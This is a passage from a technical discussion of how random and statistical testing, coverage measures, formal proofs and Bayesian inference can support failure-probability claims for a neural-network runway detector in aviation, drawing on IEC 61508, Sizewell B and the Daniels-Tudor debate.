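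| 5 | 10,510 | 13,100 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 16,960 | 20,140 | 77% | over 99.9% |

Every row gives the authority the same protection, since a detector at the limit passes at most 5 per cent of the time (1 per cent for the stricter count). A longer test gives a good detector a better chance of passing. Only the first row requires a test without failures and a new start after any failure, although Daniels and Tudor write that the mathematical models require this. The engineers must, however, choose their row before the test begins.

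Wiesbrock's formula calculates the number of tests from the failure probability engineers expect, the one they must rule out, and the error rates they will tolerate for rejecting a good network and accepting a bad one. Suppose they want a detector with half the permitted failure probability to pass 95 per cent of the time, and one at the limit to pass 5 per cent of the time. They then need about 31,500 approaches and can allow about 22 misses. That is more than ten times as many approaches as a test that allows no misses, so a developer whose network is much better than required has good reason to choose the shorter test.

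### Estimating the failure probability instead of limiting it

A different way to size a random sample is Hoeffding's inequality. If *p̂* is the share of misses in *n* independent approaches, then the chance that it differs from *p* by *ε* or more satisfies

P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ *ε*) ≤ 2 exp(−2*nε*²).

To estimate *p* to within 10⁻³ at 95 per cent confidence, the engineers set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for *n*. This gives *n* = ln(2/0.05)/(2*ε*²), or about 1.84 million approaches, more than 600 times the failure-free count.

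Most of the difference arises because the inequality holds for every possible value of *p*, including ½, where chance makes the observed rate vary most. The variance of a single result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is ½ but only about 0.001 for a detector near its limit. A sample size based on the usual bell-curve approximation is proportional to this variance. For the same margin and confidence, it is about 960,000 if *p* is ½ and about 3,840 if *p* is 10⁻³. The remaining factor of two arises because the inequality gives a guarantee that doesn't rely on the approximation.

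Wiesbrock uses a version of the less demanding calculation in which the width of the confidence interval depends on the observed failure rate. If the test produces no misses, the observed rate and the interval's width are both zero, even after only ten approaches. The exact binomial bound is safer for the low failure counts that a good detector produces.

The gap between the two methods widens as the limit becomes stricter. If the limit and Hoeffding's margin are both divided by ten, the failure-free method needs ten times as many tests and Hoeffding's needs a hundred times as many. Zakrzewski used this contrast to argue that random testing of neural networks was practical. The application, filed by the aircraft equipment company Simmonds Precision Products, concerns networks that replace a known function, for instance in measuring an aircraft's fuel. A tester draws inputs at random, runs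 both the network and the original function, and records a failure if their outputs differ by more than a set amount. The original function serves as the oracle, so nobody has to label the inputs.

The alternative was to test the network at every point of a regular grid. With 20 steps along each input, five inputs require about four million points, which is manageable. Ten inputs require 1.67 × 10¹³ points, which would take nearly ten days to test at 20 million evaluations a second, and twenty inputs would take over 400 billion years at the same rate. The number of random samples required doesn't depend on the number of inputs. For a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ and an error rate of one in a million, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's bound requires 6.9 × 10¹² samples, but the failure-free rule requires only 13.8 million. Zakrzewski considered the smaller number feasible because it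 was comparable to the size of the grids that engineers already used for fuel gauges.

Random sampling can miss a small region where the network always fails. A grid can also miss one that lies between its points, but only random sampling gives an upper bound on how often such regions will cause failures in service.

### The counts in an industrial standard

IEC 61508 is a general standard for safety-related electronic systems in industry. It grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Functions that act on demand, like the emergency shutdown of a reactor, have a limit on failures per demand, and those that run continuously have a limit on failures per hour. An annex to the standard (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, 2010) lists how much failure-free history existing software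 needs for each level. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements.

| Level | Failures per demand | Failure-free demands, 95% | 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁴ | 4.6 × 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
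| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3 × 10³ | 4.6 × 10³ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 3 × 10² | 4.6 × 10² | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ |

The last entry corrects the 4.6 × 10⁵ hours in Daniels and Tudor's reprint of the table. That figure cannot be right, because 99 per cent confidence would then take fewer hours than 95 per cent. The failure-free rule gives 4.6 × 10⁶ hours for a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and Ladkin and Littlewood give the same two figures, 3 × 10⁶ and 4.6 × 10⁶, for that limit.

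All the counts are based on the lowest failure probability in each level's band. For SIL 2 that is one failure in 1,000 demands, which takes 3,000 failure-free demands to support, although a function meets the level if it fails on fewer than one demand in 100. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the highest probability in the band instead, and so needs only 300 demands for SIL 2. Anyone who quotes a count for a level should therefore also state the failure probability it supports.

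Ladkin and Littlewood also report that many developers want to enter their operating hours in the table and read off a level. They warn that this generally won't work. The counts hold only if the software will receive inputs from the same distribution as in its recorded history, and if the record includes every failure.

### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

The same arithmetic shows how close testing can come to demonstrating that a system meets the FAA's limits for failure conditions. The table is calculated for one copy of a system running day and night without a failure.

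| Class | Limit per flight hour | Test time, 95% | Test time, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 125 days | 192 days |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 34 years | 53 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 342,000 years | 525,000 years |

Showing with 99 per cent confidence that a system meets the limit for a catastrophic condition takes about 4.6 billion flight hours. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 300 years to accumulate them.

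NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made the classic case against such testing in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit. At that rate, the system fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average, so observing one failure would take over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. They thought cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies.

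Butler and Finelli then considered two ways around the problem. The first is to find faults, repair them and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. They fitted a line to the logarithms of these figures and extended it to the required 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line implied that reaching this level would take 23 repairs, and that the last fault would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. The other five programs in the experiment gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

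The other way is to have three teams write the program separately and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two of them fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. But different programmers can make the same mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that joint failures are rare enough requires as much testing as before. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, but if the real rate were 10⁻⁷, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal any joint failures.

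Butler and Finelli saw only two options: accept much weaker requirements or give up measuring such reliability by experiment. Their argument shows only that tests cannot demonstrate the figure, not that a system is unsafe. It also does not rule out testing the runway detector against its much weaker requirement. If an approach lasts 75 seconds and the simulator runs in real time, 2,995 approaches take 62 hours on one computer.

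They also allowed one exception, for a system that acts rarely but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives one input a day needs 1.3 years. They set this case aside because few real-time systems receive inputs so rarely, and because checking each answer often takes longer than producing it.

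A runway detector is closer to the exception if one whole approach counts as one demand. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per approach, 4.6 billion simulated approaches of 75 seconds would take 10,000 computers about 13 months. This would be expensive but not absurd, and the simulator could label every image automatically. But the result would apply only to simulated approaches. If the simulator, the oracle or the profile is wrong about one approach in a million, the error in the estimated failure probability could be a thousand times the limit.

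### What invalidates the count

Extending a test after a miss raises its error rate. Suppose the engineers plan 2,995 approaches and the detector misses one runway. If they continue to 4,740, the number required when one miss is allowed, and accept the detector if it misses no more, a detector exactly at the limit has two chances to pass. It passes the first stage 5 per cent of the time and passes only at the second another 2.6 per cent of the time, so the real error rate is 7.6 per cent. After three such extensions, each to the number required for one more miss, the error rate is about 11 per cent. If the engineers could extend the test for ever, a detector exactly at the limit would be certain to pass eventually.

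Stopping early is harmless if it can only lead to rejection. Under the failure-free rule, the engineers may stop at the first miss, because the detector has already failed. They may also plan an extension from the start, provided they raise the counts enough to keep the total chance of passing a detector at the limit to no more than 5 per cent. Repeating the whole test until the detector passes is as bad as extending it without such a plan. A detector at the limit has a better than even chance of passing at least one of fourteen tests, and a report that describes only the test it passed would look sound.

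Reusing the test set is a more serious mistake, and it is easy to make with neural networks. The example detector would miss about three or four runways in 2,995 approaches. The engineers add those images to the training data, retrain the network and run the same test again. In the worst case, the network has memorised those images and is otherwise unchanged. It is now certain to pass the test, although its failure probability in service is still 1.19 × 10⁻³ and it would pass a fresh test only 3 per cent of the time.

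The engineers can spoil a test set without training on it. Suppose they make 20 versions of the network, all as poor as the example detector, and submit whichever passes the test. If the versions' misses were unrelated, at least one would pass 44 per cent of the time. Similar networks tend to miss the same runways, which would lower this figure. If all 20 versions exist before the test, the engineers can correct for this by testing each at an error rate of 0.25 per cent, a twentieth of the original 5 per cent. This roughly doubles the number of failure-free approaches needed, from 2,995 to 5,989. The correction doesn't cover a version that the engineers create after seeing the results. They must test that version on approaches that played no part in its development, which is one reason to keep testing independent of development, as Wiesbrock recommends.

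Changing the network halfway through the test has a similar effect. If the engineers run 1,500 approaches, retrain the network and run another 1,495, they have tested the final version only 1,495 times. Even with no misses, those runs support only a limit of 2 × 10⁻³, twice the permitted value. Daniels and Tudor compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without a failure with one in which engineers find and fix ten faults over the same number of hours. Neither program has any known faults at the end, but the second is likely to fail again in another 10,000 hours.

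Daniels and Tudor would let engineers keep earlier results after a change if there is a good argument that the change does not affect them. In ordinary software, the argument might be that the new code runs only when the landing gear is down. But retraining can alter every weight in a network, so a version that has improved in snow may have become worse in daylight, when nine-tenths of the approaches take place. They also restrict a claim to the hardware used in the test. Rounding the weights to fit the network on the aircraft's computer therefore counts as a change too, and engineers should do it before they start counting tests.

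A developer who expects several rounds of retraining can plan for them by testing each version at a higher confidence level. With five rounds at 95 per cent confidence, each on new approaches, the chance that some inadequate version passes could be as high as 23 per cent. Testing at 99 per cent confidence keeps that chance below 5 per cent but requires 4,603 new approaches per round.

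## Whether random tests can count as evidence of safety

A runway detector with a failure probability exactly at the 10⁻³ limit would fail the 2,995-approach test 19 times out of 20, so a pass is strong evidence if the profile, the oracle and the count are sound. But authorities can choose other kinds of evidence, and some experienced engineers deny that a program can have a failure probability at all.

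### The case for drawing tests at random

When testers pick the cases, an authority has to trust their choice. A developer who knows that the detector struggles in haze may choose mostly clear-weather cases, perhaps without meaning to. Drawing cases at random from an agreed profile removes that choice. The developer can still influence the result through the profile, the definition of a miss and the choice of which test runs to report, but an authority can settle all of these in advance. The authority could even choose the random seed itself after the developer has frozen the network.

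In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a handbook for European Space Agency suppliers, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) write that only this kind of testing directly supports an estimate of reliability. They add that it tends to reveal the most frequent failures first. The example detector's first miss would come in haze about 50 per cent of the time, in snow 42 per cent and in clear daylight 8 per cent, in proportion to each condition's contribution to the failure probability. Developers who fix failures as they find them therefore tend to reduce the failure probability most with their earliest repairs.

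Another advantage of random testing for neural networks is that testers need only the inputs and outputs. Levy and Perl (2026) base a proposal for regulating AI on this in *Bounding the Black Box*. An authority would publicly set the permitted failure probability and the conditions of use, and the developer would show by sampling that the network complies. An outside body could confirm or overturn the result by repeating the test, without seeing the weights. After an update, it would sample again.

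The proposal is stronger on procedure than on numbers. Its worked example, a camera for emergency braking in cars, sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, but Levy and Perl report no test results for it. They would calculate the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples for a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99 per cent confidence. At 20 million samples a second, this many samples would take about 3,600 years.

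### Tests written from requirements

A random test of 2,995 approaches has a 74 per cent chance of containing no example of a condition that occurs once in 10,000 approaches. If the requirements mention that condition, an engineer can test it directly. Requirements-based tests are the better evidence wherever people have foreseen a rare danger, and a failed test also shows which requirement the system violates. But these tests don't show how often the system will fail, and they miss conditions that nobody foresaw.

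The British nuclear industry uses both statistical and functional tests. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes the practice at EDF Energy, which runs the country's nuclear power stations. Its engineers first check a device against the relevant standards. They may then add statistical tests to support a failure probability, or "enhanced functional tests" to examine situations that worry them. For the drives of some large fan motors, they chose functional tests, in which they restarted the motors after letting them coast down to various speeds.

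In another case, a device had to raise an alarm if the strain on a structure changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. Engineers fed it more than 3,000 randomly varied signals, each about a minute long, and it failed to respond to some that were just over the limit. The device was rounding its time setting down to a multiple of five seconds, which was undocumented. The engineers changed the setting and ran a fresh set of random tests, which produced no failures. Deliberate tests on either side of the limit might well have found the same fault, but the fresh random tests could also support a claim about the failure probability.

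Such testing is affordable when the target is modest. Kuball puts the cost of testing a set of motor protection relays for a failure probability below 10⁻² per demand at £50,000 to £70,000. Testers may not have to choose between the two approaches. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* reports that researchers there found ways to design statistical tests that also meet traditional criteria for test coverage.

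### Neuron coverage

Because code coverage reveals little about a network, researchers looked for a substitute. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and counts as active when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. In three networks that read handwritten digits, a standard set of 10,000 test images activated only 58, 76 and 84 per cent of the neurons, which suggested that high coverage was hard to achieve.

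Others found neuron coverage easy to satisfy. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron, and reports that unusual behaviour could still appear after coverage reached 100 per cent. The conflicting findings can both be right, because the result depends on the network, the inputs and the threshold. But an authority would struggle to base a rule on a measure that varies so much.

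It is also doubtful whether higher coverage finds more faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examines seven coverage criteria on six pairings of network and dataset, with five sizes of test set, and concludes that coverage is a poor indicator of fault detection. By contrast, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) attributes the weak correlation to treating each neuron separately as on or off. It proposes a criterion based on the outputs of a whole layer together, and finds that this criterion correlates substantially with a test set's ability to reveal defects.

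Even a coverage measure that works can only rank test sets. It doesn't give a failure probability, and calculating it requires access to the network's internals. Its advantage over random testing is that it needs neither an oracle nor a profile, so developers can use it to look for gaps before anyone has labelled an image.

### Formal verification and its limits

A proof can rule out a failure for every input in a region, which no number of tests can do. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system whose prototype uses 45 small networks to advise an aircraft whether and how to turn. Each network has five inputs describing the situation, 300 neurons and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a solver that proved safety properties of these networks, which were about ten times as large as the largest networks earlier methods could handle.

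The neurons in these networks use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each case is a simple linear formula, which solvers handle well. But 300 neurons with two cases each have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth in combinations as the main obstacle. Reluplex reduces it by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

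The ACAS Xu proofs are now a standard exercise in an annual competition for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original 186 checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Tools now get 116 seconds per check. The competition also includes much larger networks.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
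|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (each of 45) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable throughout a range of situations |
| Taxiing controller with an image generator | 203,000 | 4 | The command stays close to a simple formula |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small changes to one image do not change its label |
| VGGNet-16 classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changing from one pixel to all pixels of one image does not change its label |

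Levy and Perl put the limit for solvers like Reluplex at a few thousand neurons. Newer tools can handle larger networks by calculating bounds on each layer's output, but as the networks grow, the region the proof covers shrinks to the neighbourhood of a single photograph. A proof that no slight change in brightness will make the network miss the runway in one photograph does not apply to another.

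The property is also hard to write down. The inputs of ACAS Xu are quantities such as distances and angles, so engineers can describe a dangerous situation in numbers, but nobody has a formula for which arrays of pixels show a runway. The taxiing example avoids this problem by attaching a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. A proof can then cover a range of positions, but only for images the second network can generate.

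One tool in the competition, SobolBox, looks for violations by sampling and reports that the property holds if it finds none. In the main track, 62 answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and 55 of them came from SobolBox. When the organisers relaxed their check by one part in a million and so accepted more counterexamples, another 382 of its answers turned out to be wrong. A random test without failures can put an upper limit on how often such violations occur, but it cannot exclude them.

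Proofs also have a gap, because they usually treat the network as a mathematical formula and ignore the rounding errors of the computer that runs it. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded differently. Tests on the aircraft's own computer include its rounding errors.

### Where the randomness comes from

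Daniels and Tudor's 2022 attack on software statistics continued an argument that was already decades old. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)* (2015), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Bev Littlewood dates the first of a long series of papers on the subject to 1973. Littlewood also quotes Tudor's objection that a program always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so it either works or it doesn't, and an unpredictable world does not make the program random. Daniels and Tudor add that software does not wear out as mechanical parts do, and they would offer only 1 or 0 to an engineer who insists on a figure for a program's reliability.

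Littlewood agreed that a program which fails in certain circumstances will fail whenever they recur. But it is uncertain when they will recur, and that is enough to make the failures a random process. Tudor accepted that the environment was random but still would not say that software had a reliability. Littlewood then offered to speak of the reliability of a "(software, environment) pair".

A frozen network fits this description. Its output for any given image never changes, so its chance of failure on that image is 0 or 1, as Daniels and Tudor say. The figure of 1.19 × 10⁻³ therefore depends on both the example detector and its profile. The same detector would have a failure probability about nine times as high at an airport where a fifth of approaches take place in snow.

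### State and the definition of a trial

The Bernoulli model also assumes that the failure probability is the same on every trial. Daniels and Tudor point out that most programs have *state*, meaning they store information between runs. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. Just before that run, the failure-free rule would put the failure probability below 5 × 10⁻⁵ with 95 per cent confidence, but the next run is certain to fail.

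Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these runs were never Bernoulli trials. Engineers must first define a trial with a known starting state and two possible outcomes, then argue that its chance of success is always the same, whatever happened in earlier trials. A counter that carries over from one run to the next breaks this condition, and resetting the memory before each trial restores it. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, add that in 1997 they had published ways of handling state. Daniels and Tudor concede that the model may suit a simple safety interlock with no state.

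Like an interlock, a frozen *feedforward* network retains nothing from one input to the next. The software around it can, such as a tracker that carries the positions of the runway's corners from one image to the next. If each trial is a whole approach and the tracker is reset before it, the tracker's errors don't carry over between trials. Anything that lasts longer, such as a camera calibration that drifts during the day, has to be either reset for each trial or sampled at random along with the weather.

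Independence is easier to arrange in tests than in service, where bad weather can affect many approaches in succession. Suppose an aircraft tries again in the same conditions whenever the detector misses the runway. If the two attempts were independent, the detector would miss on both about 1.4 times in a million. But the first miss probably happened in haze or snow, which makes a second miss more likely, so the true figure is about 29 in a million, even if only the weather links the two attempts. The average failure probability is still correct, but engineers can't square it to get the probability of two misses in the same weather.

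### Sizewell B

Littlewood and Strigini's main example of the method working is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its computer-based protection system has to shut down the reactor when something goes wrong, and the requirement was a failure probability of at most 10⁻³ per demand. This modest figure was enough because a separate hard-wired system provided a second line of defence. Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, report that engineers subjected the final version to 5,000 simulated demands to support the claim at 99 per cent confidence. The failure-free rule requires 4,603 demands for that level of confidence.

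The Bernoulli model suits this system unusually well. Operators normally reset the system after each shutdown, so it starts from the same state each time. Demands are rare and may come a year apart. The oracle is simple because every simulated emergency should lead to a shutdown. The profile consists of known types of event, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, each with an estimated frequency and a typical effect on temperatures, pressures and flows.

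The runway detector has the same numerical target and almost as simple an oracle, since every approach has a runway to find. Its operational profile is far harder to get right, because a few physical quantities describe a reactor emergency, while a camera image has perhaps a million pixels, any of which may affect the output. Sizewell B is therefore a counterexample to the claim that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability for safety-critical software, but it is weaker support for demonstrating one for software that processes images.

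The tests were also only part of the evidence. The British regulator first asks for evidence that the developers worked to the relevant standards, and then for independent checks on the finished system, including statistical testing.

### Conditions that change

Daniels and Tudor's next example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Littlewood and Strigini call such a test a textbook mistake, because the testers should have sampled from all the dates on which the program would run. They argue that the misuse of a method is no reason to give it up.

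Their remedy works on a test bench, where engineers can set the clock to any date, but not for records of past service. Ladkin accepts that such records give no confidence about later dates, and describes the usual practice of isolating the part of the program that uses the date and analysing it separately. Ladkin also mentions a harder case, in which nobody knows that an input exists. When experimenters jammed satellite navigation signals in the North Sea, a ship's radar stopped working. Its manufacturer had believed that the radar did not use those signals, but one small component relied on them for timing.

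The objection is stronger for a network than for most programs. A frozen detector doesn't depend on the date, but its inputs may change when an airport repaints its runway or installs new lights, or when the airline replaces the camera with one that renders colours differently. The detector may also depend on something nobody thought of as an input, such as a row of trees that happened to stand beside many of the runways in the training images. Engineers can search a program's code for such dependencies, but they can't find them by reading a network's weights. Littlewood and Strigini are right that this is a fault in the sampling and not in the mathematics, but the sampling is the part that engineers are most likely to get wrong.

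Levy and Perl concede that a certificate no longer holds if conditions move outside those tested. They propose an onboard monitor that would detect this and switch to a safe fallback. Such a monitor can also fail, so it would need its own failure probability.

### Clustered defects and long runs

Defects also tend to cluster. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis of a mathematical software library in which about 80 per cent of the components had no defects. Finding one defect in a component therefore makes further defects there likely, and they know of no reliability model that allows for this. Ladkin doesn't see what clustering has to do with the Bernoulli model.

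Ladkin seems to be right about a fixed version. Random testing still estimates the overall miss rate correctly even though the example detector's misses are heavily concentrated in haze and snow. Clustering matters after a repair, because a miss on one snowy approach suggests others like it, and retraining on that single image is unlikely to fix them all. Testers who draw a new sample for each version, as they should anyway, will see whether the retraining worked.

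Daniels and Tudor also doubt that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, because an hour-long test gives no confidence about the second hour. Ladkin answers that the Bernoulli model counts trials, not hours, and that a million trials are the same evidence however many copies perform them. A network with no memory supports Ladkin's view, because running it longer does not change its behavior. But running time can affect the computer and camera around it, and an approach simulated from a fresh start would not reveal a fault that appears only after ten hours of flight.

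### Inputs that somebody chooses

Daniels and Tudor mention the flight simulator hidden in Excel 97, which opened after an elaborate series of keystrokes, and warn that an attacker could plant a harmful function in the same way. Ladkin replies that the failure probability already includes the trigger if it occurs by chance in service, but admits that the modelling becomes difficult if it doesn't.

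This gap is serious for the runway detector. Suppose someone tampers with the training images so that the network ignores any runway with a certain mark painted beside it. The mark has practically no chance of appearing in a random test and adds nothing to the failure probability calculated from the profile. At an airport where an attacker paints the mark, the detector fails on every approach. Because every aircraft carries the same frozen network, the attacker can repeat the attack at will. Levy and Perl's certificates do not cover malicious inputs, and neither do aviation's own methods for random faults.

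They also warn that sampling may miss a narrow region of inputs in which the network fails badly, so an unsafe system could be certified. This worry is partly misplaced when inputs arise naturally, because the confidence bound already allows for such regions. But the bound does not hold if somebody deliberately searches for inputs that make the network fail. When such an attack is possible, a formal proof is better evidence because it covers even the worst input, though for image networks it covers only a small neighbourhood of each image.

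### What the record of DO-178C proves

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on the software development process. When they wrote, DO-178B and its successor had been in use for nearly thirty years, and more than 27,000 commercial jets were in service. They know of no aircraft lost on a passenger flight in that time because software developed under these standards failed to implement its requirements. Where software contributed to an accident, the requirements were at fault. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus ran off the end of the runway partly because its software, as specified, delayed braking devices until both main landing gear legs carried weight.

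They favour formal methods for the future. In a trial on car software with 48 planted errors, a human reviewer and two tools each found all 48. One tool, a formal one from Tudor's own company, also found another error and was 60 to 80 per cent faster. This is a good result for programs with a written design, but a trained network has no such design to check.

Littlewood and Strigini agree that the safety record is impressive, but they reply that arguing from thirty years of experience is making a statistical argument without doing the statistics. To state a probability that the same process will succeed on the next aircraft, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems achieved 10⁻⁹ and that following the standard was the reason. Both sides accept that testing cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁹ before an aircraft enters service. Littlewood and Strigini object that Daniels and Tudor use this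 limit to dismiss statistical methods for systems with much weaker requirements, where those methods work.

Ladkin adds a case in which relying on process leads to an odd result. A colleague's company makes industrial sensors that have not had a software failure in decades. The sensors predate IEC 61508, which nominally requires the company to rewrite the software before using them in a new safety-critical application. The company would have to give up a program with a long record of reliability for one with no record.

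The case for random testing is even stronger for neural networks. DO-178C's good record comes from programs whose code engineers could trace to requirements, which they can't do with a network's weights. Random testing works as well on a network as on other programs, and the Bernoulli model is easier to defend because the network has no state. Random testing could also expose a mistake like the one in Warsaw, provided that the testers judge each landing by whether the aircraft stops in time and the profile includes landings in which one leg touches down late.

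Littlewood and Strigini would use a record of good development practice to give a rough initial probability that a system meets its requirement, then improve that estimate with results from testing and service. For ordinary aircraft software, engineers could base the initial figure on thirty years of experience. Nobody has a comparable record for neural networks, so the initial figure for them would have to rest on weaker evidence.

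## Updating a failure estimate and directing the next batch of tests

Bayesian inference combines an initial belief with test results. Before testing, the engineers express what they believe about the failure probability *p* as a probability distribution, called the *prior*. They then use the test results to update the prior to another distribution, the *posterior*, which gives the probability that *p* is below the limit. A confidence bound doesn't give that probability. However, the posterior depends on the prior, so someone has to justify the choice of prior.

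### Counting hits and misses

For tests with two outcomes, the most convenient prior is the *beta distribution*, whose density is proportional to

*p*ᵃ⁻¹ (1 − *p*)ᵇ⁻¹.

The numbers *a* and *b* set its shape, and its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the runway detector misses *k* runways in *n* approaches, the probability of that result is proportional to *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Bayes' theorem multiplies this by the beta density, which gives another beta distribution with the *k* misses added to *a* and the *n* − *k* hits added to *b*.

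Setting *a* = *b* = 1 gives the *uniform prior*, in which every value of *p* is equally likely. After 3,000 approaches without a miss, *a* is still 1 and *b* is 3,001. The probability that *p* exceeds 10⁻³ is then 0.999³⁰⁰¹, or about 5 per cent. If the detector misses the next runway, *a* becomes 2 and the probability rises to about 20 per cent. About 1,740 more approaches without a miss would bring it back to 5 per cent.

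The uniform prior is pessimistic about the detector, although it looks neutral. It implies an average failure probability of one half and only one chance in a thousand that the detector meets its requirement. Statisticians also use other priors to express ignorance, such as the *Jeffreys prior*, where *a* and *b* are both ½. With that prior, the same 3,000 successes leave a 1.4 per cent chance that *p* exceeds 10⁻³, less than a third of the figure from the uniform prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that the choice of prior matters little when there are plenty of data, but can seriously affect the conclusion when there are few failures or none.

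The posterior depends only on the counts, so it is the same whether the engineers planned 4,741 approaches from the start or extended a shorter test after a miss. If detectors really came from the prior, at most 5 per cent of those accepted at a 5 per cent threshold would be inadequate, however the engineers decided when to stop. But this limit is only an average over all detectors, so an authority that wants to limit the chance of accepting any given inadequate detector still needs a test plan fixed in advance.

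### Even odds of another clean run

The posterior also predicts future performance. After *n* approaches without a miss, starting from the uniform prior, the chance that the next *m* will also go without a miss is the average of (1 − *p*)ᵐ over the posterior:

∫ (*n* + 1)(1 − *p*)ⁿ (1 − *p*)ᵐ d*p* = (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

With *n* = 3,000, the detector has a 3,001/3,002 chance of finding the next runway and a 3,001/6,001 chance, just over one half, of finding all of the next 3,000.

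Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived this result for software that runs continuously. They described the prior belief about the failure rate by a gamma distribution, the counterpart of the beta distribution for rates. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is

[(*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)]ᵃ.

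Here *a* and *b* again describe the prior. For an observer who knows nothing, represented by *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the result is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), which is one half when *t* equals *t*₀.

The engineers can be 95 per cent sure that the detector meets its requirement and still put the chance of a miss in the next 3,000 approaches at about one half, because the requirement allows some misses. Even a detector with half the permitted failure probability usually has at least one miss in 3,000 approaches. To be 99 per cent sure of no misses in the next 3,000, the engineers would first need about 297,000 approaches without a miss.

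Testing alone is impractical for the strictest aviation requirements. An observer with no prior belief who wants even odds that a system will run for 10⁹ hours without failure must first watch it run that long without failure. A moderately favourable prior helps little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the tests last only a thousand, so the observer essentially has to believe the system meets the goal before the tests begin.

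### The worst prior that fits a partial belief

Few engineers could defend a complete prior distribution for *p*, but they might defend a single statement, such as "we are 90 per cent sure that *p* is at most 10⁻⁴". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, and some favour the detector much more than others. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the final claim, and takes that confidence as the result.

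Let *θ* be the belief that *p* is at most *ε*, and suppose the engineers want to claim that *p* is at most a less demanding limit *p*₀. If the tests produce no failures, the worst prior has just two points. It places the favourable probability *θ* exactly at *ε*, because a detector there is less likely to produce a clean record than any better one, so the record supports it least. It places the remaining 1 − *θ* just above *p*₀, where an inadequate detector is hardest to expose. After *n* successes, the confidence in *p*₀ is at least

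*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ].

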